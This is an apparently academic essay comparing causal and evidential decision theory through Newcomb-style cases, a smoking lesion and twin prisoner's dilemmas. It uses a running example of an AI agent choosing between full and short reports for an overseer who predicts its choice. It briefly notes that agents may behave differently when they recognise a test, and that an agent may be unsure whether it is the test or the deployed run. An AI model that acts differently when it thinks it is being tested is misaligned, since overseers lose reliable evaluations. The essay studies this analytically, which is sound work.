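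The timing of the choice matters much more. Suppose the agent can make itself a reliable writer of full reports before the overseer examines it. Doing so would cause a favourable forecast and be worth 99 points, so CDT recommends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how causalists can accept this but still hold that the later act is irrational. They assess the act given the agent's circumstances at the time, regardless of what it did beforehand. An agent that follows CDT may therefore have good reason to dispose itself to act in ways that CDT counts as mistakes.

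### Three formulas

Causalists agree about the report case but calculate expected utility in different ways. In his paper on counterfactual decision theory, Gallow orders their formulas by how much each assumes is determinate about what would happen. In all of them, P is the agent's degree of confidence and V is how much the agent values something.

Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper after him, used probabilities of counterfactuals about outcomes. If "A > O" means that outcome O would result if the agent did A, the expected utility of A is:

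U(A) = Σ P(A > O) × V(O), summed over the possible outcomes

This works only if exactly one outcome would result from each act. Otherwise it can assign a sure loss a value of zero, as it did with the $100 bet on a coin.

Lewis and Skyrms used dependency hypotheses instead. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K), summed over the dependency hypotheses

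The report case has two such hypotheses, one in which the budget is in place and one in which it is not. A hypothesis can also assign chances to various outcomes instead of specifying a single one, which is how Lewis's theory avoids the problem with the coin.

EDT's formula differs from CDT's only in using P(K | A), the probability of K given that the agent does A, in place of P(K). Lewis, whom Neal quotes, considered it essential to use the unconditional probabilities.

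Lewis and Skyrms described the hypotheses differently. For Lewis, each one is a set of counterfactuals about what the chances would be if the agent chose each act. Skyrms wanted to avoid taking counterfactuals as basic, so for him each hypothesis specifies all the relevant factors that the agent cannot influence, such as the forecast and the overseer's rules. Gallow proves that the two versions agree on the expected utility of every act if three conditions hold. Each hypothesis, together with an act, must fix the chances, the agent's confidence must match those chances, and one set of hypotheses must divide up the other more finely.

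Sobel and the philosopher James Joyce used a technique called imaging:

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W), summed over possible worlds W

Here Pᴬ(W) is the probability of W after imaging on A. Imaging moves each possible world's probability to the world that would result if the agent did A there. If several worlds might result, they share the probability. Ordinary conditioning instead rules out every world where the agent does not do A and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The table compares the two methods for an agent that is equally likely to write either report and an overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time.

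| World | Initial probability | Conditioned on the full report | Imaged on the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, budget | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Full report, no budget | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Short report, budget | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Short report, no budget | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on the full report raises the probability that the agent has the budget, because most agents that write the full report have it. Imaging leaves that probability at 0.5, because an agent without the budget would still have lacked it if it had written the full report. The full report is therefore worth 89 points under conditioning, which is EDT's figure, and 49 under imaging. The short report is worth 50 under imaging.

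If there is a fact about what the chances would be after each act, and imaging uses those chances, Sobel and Joyce's formula gives the same result as Lewis's. Both give the same result as Stalnaker's when each act would be certain to lead to a particular outcome. The basic report case meets all these conditions, so the short report scores one point higher on all three formulas.

### Is counterfactual decision theory a rival?

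Most of these theories rely on counterfactuals, so it is not obvious what makes them causal. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory, which Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper proposed, is distinct from CDT proper and better than it. Gallow replies that it is a version of CDT.

In one of Hedden's examples, you want a window broken, and somebody else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the breakage, but it would be wasted effort, because the window would have broken anyway. Hedden accepts that every existing version of CDT tells you not to throw. He objects that this conflicts with the theory's guiding thought, that you should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

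Gallow answers by distinguishing two causal relations. Token causation holds between particular events, such as your throw and the breaking of the window. Causal influence requires that one thing make a difference to another, and your throwing makes no difference to whether the window breaks. Gallow argues that the founders of CDT meant influence, although he admits that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote as if they meant token causation. The distinction can matter when an agent is deciding whether to write a full report and an automatic log would give the overseer the same information anyway. Writing the report may cause the overseer to be informed, but under CDT that is no reason to write it.

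Hedden also considers someone who wants to take a walk for its own sake. A walk does not cause itself, so a theory that counts only what an act causes would seem to ignore the walk's value. Gallow points out that Lewis's formula assigns a value to the act and the dependency hypothesis together, so it includes whatever the agent cares about in the act itself. The report case relies on this, because the lost point represents the effort of writing. Hedden's remaining objection is about bets on the laws of nature and the distant past, which raise separate problems for CDT.

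Gallow makes the stronger case about the history. Even Skyrms, who was the most wary of counterfactuals, said he could accept a counterfactual formulation of his theory. Hedden says his only disagreement with Joyce is terminological. Gallow adds that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce had a practical reason to prefer the word "causal", since they wanted to include people who agreed that an agent should ignore what it cannot influence but analysed influence differently.

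Lewis and Hedden have one substantive disagreement. Lewis denied that there is always a fact about which outcome would result, but assumed that there is a fact about the chances of each outcome. Hedden believes that anyone who doubts the existence of the first kind of fact should sometimes doubt the second too.

### When there is no fact about the chances

Lewis had doubts about his own assumption, and said that if it failed he might have to choose between his approach and Sobel's. Joyce argues that it does fail. He asks the reader how likely it is that, if they had one more child than they ever actually have, she would become a dentist. He thinks there is no answer, because nothing in the actual world makes one figure more reasonable than another.

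For such cases Joyce only sets limits on how confident the agent should be, supposing it does A, that some event would happen. Its confidence must be at least the chance it expects the event would have, and at most one minus the chance it expects the event would have of not happening. The two limits are equal if there is a fact about the chance in every case the agent considers possible. Otherwise there is a gap between them.

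A gap of this kind can leave CDT without a definite verdict even when the forecast is fixed. The following addition to the report case was invented for illustration. Suppose the overseer may audit a short report after the agent hands it in, and the agent loses 50 points if it does. The overseer never audits full reports. Whether it would audit a short one depends on how a reviewer would react to a text that the agent may never write. Suppose the facts determine only that the chance of an audit would be between 0.01 and 0.05.

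The expected loss from an audit is then between 0.5 and 2.5 points, while writing the short report gains 1 point, so the short report could be anywhere from 0.5 points better to 1.5 points worse. The two reports are equal when the chance of an audit is 0.02. The probability of the budget does not affect the comparison, because it is the same for both reports. Holding the forecast fixed therefore does not determine which report is better, and neither does anything else in the case.

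Joyce's limits produce exactly this range if the agent is 1 per cent confident that an audit would be certain if it wrote the short report, 95 per cent confident that an audit would then have no chance of happening, and 4 per cent confident that there would be no fact about the chance. The lower limit counts only the 1 per cent, which gives 0.01. The upper limit counts everything except the 95 per cent, which gives 0.05. Joyce's requirement allows any figure in between, including some on which the agent should write the short report and others on which it should write the full one.

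An agent can always choose a figure by averaging the chances across all the worlds that might result, weighted by how probable it considers each one. Gallow mentions this as a way of staying within Joyce's limits. If the average is 0.03, the expected loss is 1.5 points and the full report is better by half a point. But the weights come from the agent's opinions, and if there is no fact about the chance, nothing about what would have happened makes 0.03 correct rather than 0.015.

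This problem arises only in fairly close decisions. If an audit subtracted 10 points, the expected loss would be at most 0.5 points and the short report would be better across the whole range. If it subtracted 200, the expected loss would be at least 2 points and the full report would always be better. EDT would favour the full report in all these cases, because with an overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time, the full report is ahead by 79 points even before audits are counted.

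### A predictor that uses statistics

Discussions of Newcomb's problem usually don't explain how the predictor works. Neal suspects that this misleads people, and his August 2026 paper describes a predictor that would need no new technology. It sorts people into categories and uses records of how often people in each category take one box. Neal treats a predictor that simulates a person's thoughts as a separate case, in which he believes CDT itself favours one-boxing.

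The categories can combine ordinary facts. Neal's example defines 16 categories from four facts: whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. The facts do not have to influence the choice directly. Height, for instance, may be useful because it is a clue to someone's sex.

A predictor that forecasts the more common choice in each group would usually be more accurate for one-boxers than for two-boxers, or the reverse. Suppose that 80 per cent of people are in a group where 5 per cent take one box, and the rest are in a group where 55 per cent do. The predictor would correctly predict 73.3 per cent of one-boxers and 89.4 per cent of two-boxers. It can equalise these figures by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one. It would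 then correctly predict 77 per cent of each.

Neal's other examples give best accuracies of 70.7 and 94.12 per cent. All of these figures are calculated from invented proportions, but they are far above the 50.05 per cent at which CDT and EDT begin to conflict. The closest thing to real data is an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program, which did not exist, had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65 per cent took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that, applied to those answers, would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal considers this an overestimate, since they tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to find it. The stakes were only about a dollar.

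A real predictor would have trouble gathering its records. People may not do what they say they would do, so the predictor has to watch people who believe that the money is real and the forecasts are good. At first it has no forecasts, so it must deceive them about this. Their choices may also depend on the accuracy it claims, so it must repeat the trials until the claim matches the accuracy it can achieve. Overseers who test AI agents have a similar problem if the agents behave differently when they recognise a test.

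Participants also know things about themselves that the predictor does not. If a participant does not know her category and has no other relevant information, the predictor's overall accuracy applies to her exactly. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she is like the philosophy student on the game show. Neal also considers cases in between, including one where the predictor is 70 per cent accurate and sorts people into two categories, containing 80 and 20 per cent of the population. A participant who knows her category but has no idea how its members tend to choose should put the predictor's accuracy in her own case at about 72 per cent if she is in the larger category and 63 per cent if she is in the smaller. Neal regards private knowledge as the biggest threat to a real version of the problem, but thinks his argument needs only a case that people can easily imagine.

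He argues for taking both boxes on the grounds that some common cause makes the forecast match the choice. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and family ties. Any of these differences might explain the predictor's success, and a participant has little idea which. But taking both boxes pays $1,000 more on every possible explanation, so she does not need to know which is true.

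Neal supports this by varying a standard example. In the original, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Defenders of EDT often say they can agree, because someone who notices the desire already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would provide. In Neal's version, everyone has the same desire, and the lesion affects which decision theory people follow. Deciding to smoke is then evidence of the lesion, but Neal still thinks it is the right decision. Ahmed calls such a lesion absurd, because it would also have to make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation. Neal answers that we can imagine a population where everyone has heard of it. He accepts that his verdict is an intuition that defenders of EDT may not share.

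### One forecast for everybody

In Neal's "impersonal" variant, the predictor estimates what proportion of a whole population would take one box, instead of forecasting each person's choice. If the estimate is more than half, everyone's opaque box contains the million, and otherwise nobody's does. Suppose participants know only that the proportion is either 80 or 20 per cent, and consider the two equally likely. A participant who thinks she is typical should treat her choice as evidence about the majority. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do is 0.5 × 0.8 divided by (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.8. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000.

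Under CDT she should take both boxes, and the variant makes this look more natural. The predictor has not examined her. Within any population, either everyone gets the million or nobody does, and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so one-boxers cannot point to greater winnings than the two-boxers around them as evidence that they chose well. Neal admits that the variant may be hard to set up in practice, because participants know which population they belong to and may not think they are typical of it.

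Overseers' decisions based on measured rates resemble this variant more than the original problem. Suppose an overseer tests a sample of agents and gives every agent of that type the budget if most of the sample write full reports. With the same probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, the full report is worth 79 points under EDT and the short one 20. But whether or not the overseer gave them the budget, agents that write short reports finish one point ahead of those that write full ones.

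The best evidentialist objection adapts Ahmed's reply to a similar argument from the philosopher John Pollock. Pollock supposed that the predictor relies on a gene. He argued that because anyone who had taken a genetic test would take both boxes whatever the result, people should do the same without a test. Ahmed replied that the two problems differ because the choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test. Anyone who dismisses this difference because the choice has no influence on the box is already assuming that EDT is wrong.

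The same applies to Neal's comparison between people in one population. A participant does not know which population she is in, and her choice is evidence about it. Across two populations of equal size, one with 80 per cent one-boxers and the other with 20 per cent, the average one-boxer receives $800,000 and the average two-boxer $201,000. A causalist will answer that these averages compare people whose boxes the predictor filled differently, and that nobody could have moved to the richer population by choosing one box. That is true, and a defender of EDT does not deny it. Neal's variant does show that a case for one-boxing cannot depend on the predictor having responded to the individual chooser. Neal suspects that some people would still take one box.

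## The evidential answer, which treats the choice as a sign of the prediction

Followers of EDT accept that writing the full report does not bring about the budget, but they deny that this matters. They compare the points the agent can expect if it writes each report. If the overseer is right 90 per cent of the time, the agent can expect 89 points if it writes the full report and 10 if it writes the short one.

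Leaving causation out makes the theory simpler. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out, probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while many philosophers find causal influence obscure. EDT's formula also gives the same answer for any list of states, provided each state together with an act settles everything the agent cares about. On Richard Jeffrey's account of utility, an act's expected utility under EDT equals the utility of the act itself, which is roughly how much the agent would welcome the news that it performs the act. On this account, CDT sometimes recommends an act that the agent finds less desirable than an alternative.

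EDT also does not need facts about what would have happened. Suppose again that the overseer may audit a short report, and that if the agent never writes one, there is no fact about how likely an audit would have been. CDT then gives no definite verdict. An agent using EDT asks how likely an audit is if it does write a short report. This is a question about an ordinary future event, because in that case an audit either will or will not happen. The agent may have little evidence, but its estimate does not depend on which possible worlds are closest. The same is true when the overseer forecasts so late that the worlds tied for closest contain different forecasts. EDT then requires only an estimate of how often forecasts match reports.

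*Two-boxing is irrational* turns this difference into an argument against CDT. Someone who takes one box aims to get a million. Someone who has decided to take both expects only a thousand, and his aim is to get more than he would have got from one box. The paper holds that a counterfactual aim like this can justify an act only if it leads to a plain aim, one the agent can state without a counterfactual. For example, a negotiator who wants to do better than his rival would have done, and who believes the rival would have made a million, has the plain aim of making more than a million. The paper argues that no plain aim can justify two-boxing.

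Causalists can reject the principle. Even if they accept it, the argument may not apply to the report case. The paper allows that Hume's farmer, who knows that his neighbour will not help him whatever he does, can justify not helping the neighbour by his aim of spending the day in leisure. An agent that writes a short report has a similar aim, because the lost point represents effort. Whether saving that effort is worthwhile depends on how to calculate the expected points, which EDT and CDT disagree about.

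### The argument from wealth

Ahmed has several arguments against CDT, including one from bets on an agent's own past. But the best-known argument for EDT, according to Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, is the challenge in their title, which asks causalists why they are not rich if they are so clever. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes their version, which has four steps:

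1. One-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational. Causalists can accept the averages, which the agent in the report case knows before it chooses, and still deny that a worse average makes a choice irrational.

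The fact that followers of EDT end up richer would show that EDT gives better advice if rational choice simply meant choosing the act with the best average return. But Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that this average return is just EDT's expected utility, so causalists already reject that principle. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which EDT's followers end up richer because it gives better advice.

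Wells then describes a case where the same inference fails. An observer looks at people's eyes and puts $1 million in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue ones. Suppose blue-eyed people happen to take one box while others take both. The one-boxers are much richer, but only because they have blue eyes, and each of them has passed up $1,000. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have the brain property the predictor rewards. Schwarz compares the argument to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. In the report case, agents with the budget likewise do better than agents without it, whatever they write.

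An evidentialist can reply that people know their own eye colour. A blue-eyed chooser already knows that the million is probably there, so even EDT tells her to take both boxes, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser does not know whether she has the brain property, and her choice is evidence about it. The comparison shows that unequal opportunities can explain a difference in wealth, but not that an agent should ignore evidence about which opportunities it has.

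Some causalists seem to say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. If two-boxing is rational, causalists should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem.

### Whether EDT succeeds elsewhere

Greene sympathises with the demand that a rational agent should succeed, but argues that EDT does not always meet it. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT take both, as followers of CDT do. An accurate predictor foresees this and leaves the million out, so only people who would leave the visible $1,000 behind tend to become rich.

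EDT can give an agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose the agent in the report case can look up its balance before writing. If it looks, it will write the short report whatever it sees, so it can expect 10 points if the overseer is still right 90 per cent of the time. If it does not look, it will write the full report and can expect 89 points. Under EDT it should therefore give up as many as 79 points to avoid seeing its balance. In the box case, Wells calculates that the most an agent should pay to avoid the information is $799,000.

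Greene thinks the disagreement is about what to vary in a thought experiment. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing produces an extra $1,000. If we vary the agent's decision theory before the prediction, a theory that recommends one-boxing produces more money, even with transparent boxes. Sjölander's two interventions differ in much the same way. Greene prefers to vary the theory, and EDT only partly succeeds on that test.

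Wells goes further and describes a game that is fair by his standard but in which followers of EDT end up poorer. A coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, and buying it never changes what is inside. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box and sets a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is "free", the light goes on.
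- If the box contains the bill and the forecast is "buy", the light stays off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light before choosing or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose the predictor is always right. If the light is on and the agent buys the box, the box must contain the cheque, and the agent gains $3,000. If it takes the box for free, the probability of the bill is one in three, so the free box is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000. An agent that follows EDT will therefore buy the box whether the light is on or off. It can foresee this, so it pays the $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free. It loses $1,000 on average. An agent that follows CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

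According to Weatherson, Ahmed replies that this is unfair because the two agents have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that they also have different evidence in Newcomb's problem, where a follower of EDT expects a full box and a follower of CDT expects an empty one.

His own example avoids the issue. A coin lands where only the chooser can see it. The chooser says "up" or "down", and an opponent who has already predicted the chooser's strategy tries to guess how the coin landed. On heads, every theory favours "up". On tails, EDT favours "down", which pays 44 if the opponent predicted it. But this strategy reveals how the coin landed, so the chooser gets 40 on heads and averages 42 overall. Gallow's version of CDT favours "up" on tails too, so the opponent learns nothing and guesses at random. A wrong guess on heads pays the chooser 400, which raises the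 chooser's average to 127.

Weatherson does not take this to refute EDT. If the payoff of 400 were anywhere between 0 and 60, followers of EDT would be richer, although neither theory would change its advice. He concludes that defenders of EDT cannot consistently use average wealth to choose between theories, since it favours different theories in different games. He leaves open whether average wealth can support theories that evaluate whole policies. An evidentialist can still say that one-boxing has the better expected return given what the chooser knows, but this restates EDT without independently supporting it.

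### The smoking gene and the tickle defence

The smoking case that Neal varied is the standard counterexample to EDT, and it comes from a real dispute. When evidence linked smoking to cancer in the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supposes that they were right, and that someone values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
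|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | −9 |
| Don't smoke | 0 | −10 |

Suppose the probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. Under EDT, smoking is worth −7 and not smoking −2, so she should give it up. But giving it up cannot remove the gene, so she would lose a pleasure only to avoid evidence of the disease, without affecting whether she gets it.

The usual reply, called the "tickle" defence, is that her desire already provides this evidence. Ahmed's version assumes that the gene affects her choice only through her present desires and beliefs, and that she knows these well enough for the choice to add no evidence. Suppose the probability of cancer is 0.8 if she feels a craving and 0.2 if she doesn't, whether or not she smokes. With a craving, smoking is worth −7 and not smoking −8. Without one, the values are −1 and −2. EDT favours smoking by one point in both cases, as CDT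 does.

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, add that the argument from wealth has no equivalent in the smoking case. People who give up smoking to lower their risk get cancer just as often as if they had kept smoking, and they lose the pleasure. One-boxers, by contrast, usually get the million. An evidentialist can therefore recommend both smoking and one-boxing without obvious inconsistency.

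The defence works only if the gene acts through something the person can notice. If the gene instead influences how she reasons from her desires to a decision, as in Neal's version, her choice can still be evidence of the gene even when she knows her desires. EDT then implies that she shouldn't smoke, and its defenders have to accept that conclusion or, like Ahmed, dismiss such a gene as absurd.

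### What the agent knows about itself

An AI agent may have something like a craving, such as an inclination towards full or short reports. Suppose the overseer detects this inclination perfectly and agents follow it 90 per cent of the time, so the overseer's forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time. If the agent can detect its own inclination as well as the overseer can, its choice gives it no further evidence about the budget. The agent is then like someone who knows which of Neal's two groups they are in, and EDT agrees with CDT.

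But the agent has to know its own inclinations extremely well. The table shows what EDT recommends for different levels of the agent's confidence, before it chooses, that it is inclined towards full reports.

| Confidence | Probability of budget given full report | Probability of budget given short report | EDT favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Full, by 79 points |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.5 | Full, by 47.8 |
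| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.917 | Full, by 7.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | Short, by 0.1 |

For example, suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that it is inclined towards full reports. It assigns a probability of 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099, to having that inclination but writing a short report, and a probability of 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009, to being inclined towards short reports and writing one. If it writes a short report, the probability that it has the budget is therefore 0.099 divided by 0.108, or about 0.917. Even this small loss of confidence outweighs the point it would save. Because the budget is worth 100 times the effort, evidential reasoning favours the short report only when the agent is about 99.9 per cent confident of its inclination. An overseer who can inspect the agent's internal activity may well know that inclination better than the agent does.

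Complete self-knowledge causes a different problem. An agent that is certain it will write a short report gives the full report a probability of zero. The probability of the budget given a full report is then undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. *Two-boxing is irrational* notes the same result for someone who is certain that he will take both boxes. In both cases, EDT as standardly formulated can't assign a value to the option the agent is certain not to take.

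EDT's recommendation also depends on which other agents the agent considers similar to itself. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a voter who values her candidate's victory at 100, defeat at −100 and the inconvenience of voting at −1. Her vote has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, so under CDT she should stay at home. But if she thinks that 1 or 2 per cent of the candidate's supporters will decide as she does for the same reasons, her voting is evidence that they will vote too. EDT favours voting if that evidence raises the probability of victory by more than 0.005, and the size of the increase depends on how many people she thinks are like her.

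The philosopher Frank Arntzenius gave an example in which the choice of comparison seems to make EDT lose money. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it. If she will win, betting on the Red Sox wins more, and if she will lose, it loses less. Under EDT she should therefore always bet on the Red Sox, which loses 70 cents a game on average, whereas always betting on the Yankees would gain 70 cents. Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, and that it averages over the wrong set of acts. Once Mary has heard the forecast, she can compare her next bet with others that had the same forecast, and among those the Red Sox bets do better.

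The report case raises the same question. Suppose that among all the agents an overseer has tested, those that wrote full reports had the budget nine times as often as those that wrote short ones. But the overseer forecast "full" for every agent of one model. Under EDT, an agent of that model should write the full report if it knows only the general figures, and the short report if it knows the figures for its model. The natural choice is to use the narrowest group the agent knows it belongs to, since that uses more information. But a very narrow group may contain only a few agents, or one. The agent must then judge which larger group it resembles, and EDT gives no rule for this. If several judgements are equally reasonable and lead to different reports, EDT gives no definite verdict.

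CDT avoids this problem in the basic report case, where its verdict does not depend on the probability of the budget. In the case with uncertain audits, EDT has the advantage if the forecast is informative.

### Price and Liu's dilemma

Price and Liu argue that causalists cannot take the causal facts of Newcomb's problem for granted. They start from an example by the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. This continues for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for the man to keep saying it, so that nobody will have sent him a bill. Price and Liu then suppose that saying the word costs tuppence. Staying silent now saves tuppence whatever is in the envelope, just as two-boxing gains an extra $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box.

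In 1954, Dummett called the link between the word and the absence of a bill "quasi-causal", but by 1964 he was willing to call it backward causation. If it is backward causation, CDT itself recommends paying the tuppence. A causalist who disagrees needs a reason to deny that the word causes the absence of a bill.

The causalist can deny that the choice causes the prediction by using a criterion for causation that does not mention rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. The causalist must then explain why agents should respect this criterion even when those who ignore it foreseeably do better. Alternatively, the causalist can define causation through rational choice, so that A causes B if, other things being equal, it would be rational for someone who wants B to do A. But then we cannot use CDT to work out whether one-boxing is rational, because we would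 first need to know whether the choice causes the prediction, and that depends on whether one-boxing is rational.

Price and Liu prefer to define causation in this way, and think evidential reasoning then supports one-boxing. CDT also recommends one-boxing if we say that the choice causes the prediction. Alternatively, we can keep the usual meaning of "cause" and follow EDT instead of CDT in these unusual cases. Price and Liu consider the difference between these two options terminological.

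Causalists cannot settle the dispute by appealing to counterfactuals, because a one-boxer can claim that she would have been poorer if she had taken both boxes. Her claim relies on a backtracking reading of the counterfactual, and the causalist still has to explain why agents should use the standard reading instead.

Price and Liu compare causation with chance. Lewis thought an essential role of chance is to guide how confident people should be, but he allowed exceptions. If a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails, nobody should bet on heads at even odds. Price and Liu think two-boxers are like someone who takes that bet because the coin is fair.

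A causalist can explain why causes matter by pointing out that an effect still depends on the act even when something unrelated to the agent's character determines the act. Suppose an engineer chose the length of each report at random after the overseer's forecast. A full report would no longer be a sign of the budget, but it would still lose the agent a point. The causalist can say that the random choice shows what the report itself contributes. Price and Liu can reply that the agent's actual choice is not random, and that agents who write full reports in order to have the budget usually do have it. In the smoking case, by contrast, the correlation disappears among people who give up in order to avoid cancer.

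The causalist can also point out that Dummett's example differs from the report case. Dummett thought it rational to say "Click!" only if the pattern had no other causal explanation. The report case has one, because the overseer studied the agent and allotted the budget accordingly. A causalist could therefore pay the tuppence in Dummett's example and still write the short report. Price and Liu would probably answer that writers of full reports foreseeably do better whatever the explanation. But their challenge then relies on the argument from wealth, and Wells's reply that those agents had the budget before they wrote anything applies to it too.

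## When the overseer predicts by running a copy of the agent

An overseer can predict an agent's choice by running a copy of the agent instead of relying on statistics. Lewis regarded such simulation as the ideal way to predict someone. Simulation changes the problem because the copy faces the same choice and reasons about it exactly as the agent does. From here on, we assume that the copy is exact and that neither run contains any sign of whether it is the agent or the copy.

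### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if neither does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players are exact copies. Suppose an operator copies an AI agent and gives both copies the same choice in separate but identical surroundings. Each copy can send 100 points to the other or take 1 point for itself, and each wants points only for itself.

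| | The copy sends 100 | The copy takes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Send 100 to the copy | 100 | 0 |
| Take 1 | 101 | 1 |

These are the report case's payoffs with one point added to each. Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other player's choice in place of the forecast. Under CDT, the agent should take the point, since it cannot affect what its copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both finish with 1. Under EDT, sending is worth 100 and taking 1.

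Some opponents of CDT consider this the clearest case against it. Both copies run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, so unless the hardware fails, they will do the same thing and the outcomes worth 101 and 0 cannot occur. The causal calculation includes those outcomes anyway. Suppose the agent is 1 per cent confident that its copy will send. Under CDT, sending is then worth 1 point and taking is worth 2. But the agent knows that it will finish with 100 if it sends, so it should not expect only 1. Nobody in this case hands out rewards, so the complaint causalists sometimes make about Newcomb's predictor, that it rewards irrational people, does not apply. The argument is weaker if the copies receive different inputs, because one might then send while the other takes.

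In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that players who cooperate do better in this kind of game, but still holds that each of them should defect. He thinks agents can also be designed to cooperate by changing what they care about. If each copy valued the other's points as much as its own, CDT would recommend sending, because sending adds 100 points to the total and taking adds 1.

Neal also defends defection in a case where the players are merely similar. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, can each either leave in place a $1 million payment to the other or replace it with a $1,000 payment to herself. Sue's choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts the choice of any other embezzler of the same type. Within any population of embezzlers paired at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 worse off on average than those who defect. Neal suspects that people who find defection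 wrong are having a moral reaction, which the assumption that the players are completely selfish is supposed to rule out.

His comparison does not carry over to exact copies, because either both copies send or both take. No pair has a taker that finishes ahead of a sender, so the causalist has to rely on the counterfactual claim that a sender would have had 101 points if it had taken the point instead.

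### Uncertainty about which run one is

In the report case, a defender of CDT can also point out that the agent cannot tell whether it is the deployed run or the test run. If it is the test run, its report has an ordinary causal effect on the budget, because the overseer reads that report before granting anything.

Let s be the agent's credence, or degree of confidence, that it is the test run. A full report from the test run gains the deployed run 100 points. A full report from the deployed run loses 1 point of effort. If the test run's own effort does not count, the expected gain from writing the full report is:

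100s − (1 − s)

This is positive when s exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the agent thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the full report is better by 49.5 points, so CDT recommends it.

Neal made an early version of this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends one-boxing on the same grounds in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He points out that someone could base the choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. To predict such a person reliably, a predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of them. The person therefore can't rule out being that copy.

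The formula assumes that the agent in the test run values what the deployed run receives. If the agent values only what its own run receives, the 100s term drops out, because the test run receives nothing regardless of what the agent writes. Writing the full report then has an expected loss of 1 − s, so CDT again recommends the short report.

Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, because a simulated participant has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that it isn't the real one. People also change from minute to minute, so someone who cares nothing for a near-duplicate has little reason to care about their own future self. The doubt is reasonable for people, but decision theorists usually take an agent's aims as given, and wanting something only for oneself is not obviously a mistake. For an AI agent, whether the test run cares about the deployed run's payoff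 depends on what the points represent. If the agent wants its task done well and the budget would help, both runs want the deployed run to have it, but if each run wants the budget for its own use, the test run has nothing to gain.

The same uncertainty does not change what CDT recommends in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Whichever copy the agent is, taking the point gains it one point and does not affect what it receives from the other copy. If each copy cared about the other as much as itself, CDT would recommend sending even if the agent knew which copy it was.

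In his 2026 paper, Neal works through the simulation case of the two-box problem. He assumes that the participant wants the real participant to do well and is equally likely to be the real or the simulated one. Under CDT, one-boxing is then better by $499,500, however accurate the simulation is. Under EDT, it is better by $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy. For a near-perfect simulation, the CDT figure is about half the EDT figure because it includes the effect of only one of the two participants' choices.

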